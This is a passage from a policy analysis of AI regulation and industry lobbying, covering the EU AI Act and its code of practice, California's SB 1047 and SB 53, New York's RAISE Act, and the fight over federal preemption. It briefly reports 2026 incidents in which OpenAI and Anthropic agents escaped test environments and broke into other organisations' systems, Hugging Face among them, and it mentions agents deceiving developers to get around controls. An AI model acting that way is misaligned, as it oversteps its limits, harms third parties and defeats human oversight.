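| Extra duties for the most capable models | None, because the main duties covered all foundation models | None | Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports, security |
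| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The governments did not get the voluntary duties, single tier of rules or explicit bar on early fines that they wanted, although the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. They did help to free most models from the risk assessments Parliament had proposed, which included checks on fundamental rights. The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which puts it in the stricter tier, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Mistral's 2023 models were far below that threshold. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable".

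Corporate Europe Observatory complained that only GPT-4 met the threshold, but Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 soon exceeded it about fourfold. Open-weight models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha plainly meant to change their governments' positions, and the positions changed after the meetings. But both governments also had their own reasons for wanting a European rival to the American developers, and Italy signed the joint paper without having a developer as prominent as Mistral. Birhane and colleagues found that the argument that regulation stifles innovation was common in news coverage of the Act's negotiations and of the AI summits, but these governments already had strong reasons to accept it.

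In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in Mistral. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing was suspicious, since other lobbyists had lobbied noticeably less late in the negotiations, but it is not evidence that Microsoft directed what Mistral said.

### Who had access to the drafters

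The Act describes developers' duties only briefly and provides for a code of practice to explain how to fulfil them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, organised the drafting. From September 2024, thirteen independent experts wrote successive drafts, and about 1,000 participants could comment on them.

Model developers had better access to the drafting than other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, used interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers to show that the experts held separate workshops for developers. Fifteen American companies were on the reported invitation list, nearly half of the total. Some 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said the organisers never sent them the promised minutes. At general meetings, these organisations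 had to submit questions in advance and could speak only if they had a slot. Civil-society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and heard there that only minor changes were still possible. As the drafting ended, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

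The Commission did not answer the investigators' questions before they published. Google complained privately to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers. The workshops are partly defensible under the Act, which lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up the code and gives civil society only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. Developers know their models best and have to carry out the code, which is a good reason to meet them separately but not to withhold the minutes.

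The Commission also hired three organisations to support the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June 2025 that campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies. The contractors mostly prepared meetings, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing "a right to privacy with regard to our customers".

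### What changed between drafts

The code's second draft, of December 2024, listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make assessing this risk optional, and the third draft, of March 2025, did so.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the Act's own preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of such risks. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of Parliament had accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text".

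This change nearly meets the capture test. The statute provides a measure of the public interest, two companies asked in writing for a specific departure from it, and the next draft contained that departure. It is uncertain whether the request caused the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler models can also discriminate, so the drafters could have reached their narrower reading from that definition alone. Their working notes might show how much weight they gave to the companies' papers.

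The drafters also partly reversed the change. Under the final code of July 2025, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But they must also consider whether a model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

Copyright caused the fiercest dispute. Early drafts would have required developers to check the copyright status of third-party datasets. Google and Microsoft objected that this reversed the burden of proof, and the third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on infringing uses was replaced by a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counted five copyright measures in the final code, including a duty to respect website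 owners' refusals when collecting data from the web. None of the five includes the checks on third-party datasets that Google and Microsoft had opposed.

Companies lost some disputes over the code. They had resisted outside evaluation, according to someone at a non-profit who took part in the drafting, but the final code requires independent evaluators for the most capable models. Exceptions include cases where a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Companies had also opposed a duty to ensure lawful access to copyrighted works, but the final code keeps a version of it for material collected from the web.

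### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had made much the same complaint about the second draft, which it called "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. The American government had also objected, in a letter reported by Euronews (2025).

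Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way. *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but no presumption that they comply with the law.

The voluntary design nonetheless gave developers leverage over the text. A code without the largest developers' signatures would have been an embarrassment, and a civil-society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials wanted to concede "enough to get them to sign". The Act itself created this leverage by making the code voluntary, so a company could use it without having captured any regulators.

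### What developers publish and what stays confidential

The main document that the Act makes every developer of general-purpose models publish is a summary of its training content. Developers also keep technical documentation about a model's design, training and testing, which the AI Office can demand, and they give a shorter version to companies that build products on the model. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. Those that follow the code send the Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries of these only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

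Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they receive confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, national security and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

Frontier developers probably did not bring about the AI Act's confidentiality article. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained a very similar article, and OpenAI did not meet Commission officials until after that proposal. Older EU laws on products such as medical devices also contained very similar articles. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, later said that the Act should not force the company to disclose business secrets, but the confidentiality duty was already in the text by then.

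TIME obtained OpenAI's lobbying paper under EU access rules, but those rules include an exception for commercial interests, so a journalist who requested a developer's safety report would probably get much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces further rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on protecting confidential information when the Commission evaluates a model or considers a fine.

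The training summary is meant to balance openness against trade secrets. The Act's preamble says the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. The Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC), says the summary must list the main data collections and explain other sources.

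How much a developer reveals depends on the source of the data. It names large public datasets, but for material licensed from rights-holders it needs only to say that it has such licences and what type of content they cover. For web data, it lists the top 10 per cent of the domains it collected from, ranked by amount of content. A developer that collected text from a million domains would therefore name 100,000, and the owner of a site among the other 900,000 could not tell from the summary whether the developer had used it.

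Writers' groups wanted a list of individual titles, which they say they need to enforce their rights. They did not get one, but the final Act kept the requirement for a public summary and extended it from copyrighted material to all training content. California has since adopted its own training-data disclosure law.

### The delay of the high-risk rules

In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that the Commission refused. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August.

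In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules as part of an "omnibus" package of amendments, which became law in July 2026. Rules for most high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

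Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the omnibus proposals with large technology companies' lobbying positions and concluded that the companies had shaped them. But Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause in June 2025, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for one on high-risk rules that September. The Commission's main justification was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) had found that industry dominated the bodies writing those standards. This dominance gave companies influence over the content of the rules, but it is not evidence that they delayed the standards on purpose.

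The Commission publicly refused to delay the rules, then proposed a delay four months later, and the companies got a large part of what they had requested. This fits corrosive capture better than the episode with OpenAI's white paper does. Yet frontier developers gained less than the manufacturers, banks and employers that build or use high-risk systems, because the omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

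### The first requests for information

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). EUbusiness notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

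The AI Office used its powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says supervision had been very cooperative until then. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

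The Commission would not name the recipients. Its spokesperson said that it had sent "simple requests for information" and that dialogue with all the companies was continuing, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. No public evidence shows that the companies asked the Commission to keep their names secret. Without the names, copyright holders must check every developer themselves to learn which ones had failed to publish a summary.

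The AI Office later sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents of summer 2026, when their AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that both companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, so the gaps were not necessarily deliberate.

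The Act may not fully cover what happened. It exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed how far it reached. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) cites Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. The Commission received the two companies' replies on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

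## State laws in California and New York

California's legislature passed two bills on frontier models in consecutive years, both by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, the much milder SB 53, exactly a year later. Developers, investors and members of Congress had written detailed letters about SB 1047, so readers can check which of their requests SB 53 met.

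### How the two bills differ

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mostly requires them to publish how they manage that risk and to follow what they publish. The table compares the two bills as they reached the governor.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
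| Size threshold | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million | Same number of operations, but most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm; state can sue for damages | None of these |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
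| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Safety framework | Detailed protocol, published with redactions | Published framework whose content is largely up to the developer, plus a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
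| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a maximum penalty of $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company it can fine. But SB 1047's large penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas a developer can incur SB 53's penalty by failing to file a report.

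SB 53 also defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's parameters if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's parameters or the loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

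SB 53 imposes some duties, such as reporting incidents, on companies that train a frontier model but have less than $500 million in annual revenue. Its civil penalties apply only to companies above that threshold. Because the threshold is based on revenue, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could fall below it.

### What the companies asked for in 2024

Anthropic sent the most detailed requests. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature made a long list of changes. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so officials who prescribed them might well choose the wrong ones. Its own safety policy had taken months to draft, and applying it to a first product had still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted the state to require each company to publish a safety plan but let the company decide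 its contents. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer should share the liability.

The legislature accepted some of these changes within weeks. It removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency, and a clause on uniform pricing for computing. It also replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with one for reasonable care. It kept three provisions that Anthropic wanted to change: the 72-hour deadline for incident reports (Anthropic wanted 15 days), whistleblower protection for contractors, and identity checks on large customers of cloud-computing companies. SB 53 later met all three requests.

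On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the version the company had proposed and the original. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. One of its remaining concerns was that the attorney general could sue to stop a developer's conduct before any harm had occurred.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise on them, and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. It did not request changes to any particular clause. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill".

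The licence Altman had requested in 2023 would also have been federal, so OpenAI was consistent about who should regulate it. Its letter supported three bills in Congress, which it described as concerning a federal testing institute, research computing and AI education, but none of them would have replaced the safety duties in SB 1047. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time.

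Meta's objections were mostly about open-weight models. In a June 2024 letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, the company complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of having to meet standards that did not exist. The final bill's shutdown requirement covered only models the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to disable copies that others had downloaded. It would still have had to take reasonable care over what people might do with those copies, which is much harder for Meta than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered, publicly supported the bill.

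### Opponents other than the large developers

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to the bill's thresholds, civil liability and shutdown requirement. Start-ups also campaigned against the bill. Mozilla (2024) joined Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI in a letter that warned of harm to open-source developers but also acknowledged benefits.

Members of Congress from the governor's own party also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, supported some provisions in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats but opposed the bill overall. She feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it too. OpenAI quoted Lofgren in its own letter, so the politicians' and the company's objections reinforced each other, but this does not show that OpenAI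 inspired the politicians' objections.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to systems not used in high-risk settings. These reasons do not explain why he later signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold, adds a revenue threshold and also applies regardless of how people use the model.

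### The expert report and the second bill

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had called SB 1047 "troubling", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, and her institute received some funding from companies including Google and IBM. But she said she feared the bill would protect large technology companies at the expense of universities and small firms, an argument those funders would have had little reason to pay for.

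The group's June 2025 report recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party assessments. It compared the risk of secrecy in AI with the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about smoking. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow these recommendations. The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, according to a California Legislature floor analysis.

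In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill still lacked the outside checks the experts had called for. Wiener agreed to add yearly audits from 2030, when the committee expected enough qualified auditors to exist. He also agreed to exempt companies with revenue below $100 million. The committee took that figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

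The bill became weaker again before it reached Newsom:

- The audits disappeared.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally, and would instead send the state confidential summaries.
- The bill stopped protecting whistleblowers at outside firms that help a developer assess its risks.
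- Theft of a model's parameters became reportable only if it led to death or injury.

The committee's analysis was written before these changes, so it does not explain them. Opponents at that stage included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group partly funded by Google. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations wanted amendments. Any of these groups, or the governor's office, could have asked for the changes.

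A late addition to SB 53 resembles a request by OpenAI. In August 2025 the company asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The signed law lets the state accept a federal standard instead, but only for incident reports and only if that standard is at least roughly as strict. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, before the final vote. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed the possibility of alignment with federal rules.

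### Was the second bill captured?

California had no comparable law before SB 53, so the bill moved existing policy towards public safety. Compared with SB 1047, it is more favourable to the industry in almost every row of the table. But SB 1047 never took effect because Newsom vetoed it, so it is a debatable baseline for measuring what the public lost.

The experts' report is a better measure of the public interest for Carpenter and Moss's test, because Newsom commissioned it and its recommendations are definite enough for others to dispute. SB 53 follows most of them. It departs from the report most clearly by omitting audits, since the report called third-party assessment "essential" and warned that developers alone could not fully understand their models' risks. The report also noted concerns that the auditing profession was immature, but an earlier version of the bill had already addressed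 those by delaying the audits until 2030.

The companies' intent is easiest to show for the incident-reporting deadline. Anthropic asked in writing for 15 days instead of 72 hours, and SB 53 allows 15 days. However, Anthropic made that request a year earlier, about a bill that was then vetoed, and it reasonably argued that a very short deadline can distract the people dealing with an incident. SB 53 also added the 24-hour rule for emergencies.

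The industry disagreed about liability. Andreessen Horowitz opposed the civil liability in SB 1047, while Anthropic had asked for developers to share liability after a catastrophe, which SB 53 did not include. SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws intact, so it does not protect them from ordinary lawsuits.

The evidence is consistent with weak corrosive capture, in which industry pressure dilutes a useful law, but does not prove it. An industry letter from the summer of 2025 asking legislators to drop the audits would make the case much stronger. The theory that large developers wanted the law to burden small rivals fits the evidence poorly, because SB 53 exempts small companies from most of its duties.

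### What SB 53 keeps confidential

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 permitted similar redactions but also gave the attorney general the right to see the full safety protocol on request. SB 53 does not include that right, so the attorney general would have to use other legal powers to obtain the full version.

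California exempts incident reports, summaries of the risks from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports from its public-records law. The state constitution requires the legislature to justify such exemptions. The legislature explained that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold the details of an unfixed security flaw, but a much weaker reason to withhold those of an old incident whose causes no longer exist.

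Starting in 2027, the public will instead get a yearly summary of incidents that does not name the developers. The Assembly committee proposed these summaries because it worried that only the attorney general would learn of serious risks. Officials may pass the full reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they must first consider the risk to trade secrets.

Anthropic asked for some of this secrecy. In a July 2024 letter, it proposed that developers publish their safety plans "redacted as appropriate" and warned that broad whistleblower protection could lead to leaks of intellectual property. Wiener said he allowed redactions in SB 53 to protect intellectual property. The exemption for incident reports came from amendments that Wiener and the Assembly committee agreed on in July 2025, and the committee did not attribute it to any company. Legislators also had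 a precedent in SB 1047, which had exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public-records requests.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The California committee also listed audits and whistleblower protection among the bill's provisions, but it was citing an earlier version than the one the legislature passed.

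Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after its sponsors agreed to amend it. She had first proposed replacing most of the text with language from SB 53, and technology companies had lobbied her for changes. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and adopts California's revenue threshold of $500 million. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

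The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, and the amendments created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. California has no such office. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law but still called for federal legislation.

Hochul's changes come closer to meeting the capture test than Newsom's veto does, because they moved a bill that both houses had passed towards terms the industry had already accepted in California. But she also had reasons that did not depend on lobbying. Using the same definitions and documents in two large states reduces duplicate work, and President Trump had just ordered a federal campaign against state AI laws.

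### xAI's lawsuit over training data

California's AB 2013, which Newsom signed the day before he vetoed SB 1047, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Unlike SB 53, the law has no clause letting companies redact trade secrets.

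xAI sued the state at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets and its methods of preparing them were trade secrets, because a competitor who knew them could copy its approach. Forcing it to publish them would therefore take its property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. It also claimed that the law was unconstitutionally vague and violated its freedom of speech by compelling it to make statements.

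In March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its trade secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win. The ruling does not decide the case, and xAI could still present more specific evidence.

xAI's argument is strongest if AB 2013 requires an exact list of datasets. If a broad summary is enough, xAI has less to lose, but copyright holders learn less. The AI Act's training summary involves the same trade-off.

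### OpenAI's subpoenas to campaign groups

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it, some of which had also campaigned for AI regulation. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Musk, who was trying to stop OpenAI from changing its corporate structure.

One recipient was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which was sponsoring SB 53. He said a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening in August, while the legislature was still considering the bill. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those to legislators and former OpenAI employees. He refused to hand over any documents. Another group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked which journalists and congressional offices the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

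Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

Kwon's explanation is plausible for the questions about Encode's funding, but less convincing for the requests for messages about SB 53, which was not at issue in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers may have drafted the requests too broadly, as lawyers often do, but a small organisation still has to spend time and pay legal fees to answer them. The subpoenas did not stop the bill, which the legislature passed the following month with Encode still among its sponsors.

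### The Illinois liability bill

WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability. A company representative had testified for the bill, and a spokesperson confirmed the company's support. The bill would protect a developer from liability if its model contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer must have published safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

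OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. But a careless developer could escape liability for a disaster just by having published the right documents, as long as it had not been reckless. Anthropic opposed the bill. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, it had proposed nearly the reverse, that a published safety plan should count as evidence against a developer if the plan fell short of best practice and contributed to a catastrophe.

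## The campaign to override state laws, and its election money

The technology industry's main argument for preemption is the patchwork of state rules that OpenAI complained of in Illinois. From January 2027, a large frontier developer will have to satisfy both California and New York, which set different deadlines for reporting a serious incident and can each seek penalties. Congress could replace the two states' duties with a single federal set. It could also bar states from imposing such duties and put nothing in their place, which would let developers decide how much to disclose.

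The 2025 proposals to override state laws included no binding federal safety rules to replace them, while the main House bill of 2026 included some. Meanwhile, AI companies, their executives and their investors put more than $100 million into the elections that would decide who voted on the issue.

### One rulebook or fifty

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption.

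CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, made a more concrete argument at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said that some state laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do so, and that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. These difficulties are real, but they have little to do with the state laws on frontier models, which largely spare small companies.

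Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. He accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks but opposed a three-year ban on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

If Congress overrides the state laws before it passes federal ones, developers will have no binding duties of this kind in the meantime. They will also lose their best reason to accept a federal law, which is that it would free them from the state laws.

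### From the moratorium to the executive order

In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. The exchange would have been uneven, since companies could have stopped cooperating at any time while states would still have been barred from enforcing their laws. Republicans in Congress then added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. This went further than OpenAI's proposal because it required nothing of developers in return. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

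Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November. That attempt failed too. OpenAI was still pushing for preemption the following April, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026).

President Trump acted without Congress on 11 December 2025 by signing Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Butler objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Preempting state law normally requires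 an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has empowered to make one.

The administration's pressure may have had more effect outside the courts. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law with reservations, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change he already wanted.

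In Utah, Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53 that would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. In February a White House office wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. It is unknown whether any developer asked for the letter. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a June Republican primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the pressure on states and a request from CCIA to veto it.

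In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission cannot preempt state law. Carpenter and Moss's reasoning implies that such a statement from an agency deserves closer scrutiny than a bill with the same effect.

### The bills of 2026

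Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a discussion draft in March that would write Trump's order into law. In her office's announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she rejected "AI amnesty" and called for federal protections for children and creators.

The main House effort began in June with a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Industry, civil-society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI rejected it within hours. A letter against the ban was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42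 states.

Obernolte and Trahan responded by narrowing the preemption. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, but only in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce their general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the targets.

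For a large developer, the bill was in several ways stricter than the California law it would displace:

- It required a yearly independent audit, which SB 53 does not.
- It counted a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt.
- It let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- It set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, against at most $1 million under SB 53.

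The bill's coverage depended partly on spending, so a start-up with revenue just above $50 million would face the audits if it had spent $1 billion on AI development in three years, though SB 53 would exempt it from most duties. The consumer group Public Knowledge came to support the bill after the change to preemption, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and complained that whistleblowers had no channel for reporting violations.

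On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan outlined a version with "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected the public more than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Binding federal duties for developers | Status in early December 2026 |
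| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year freeze | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
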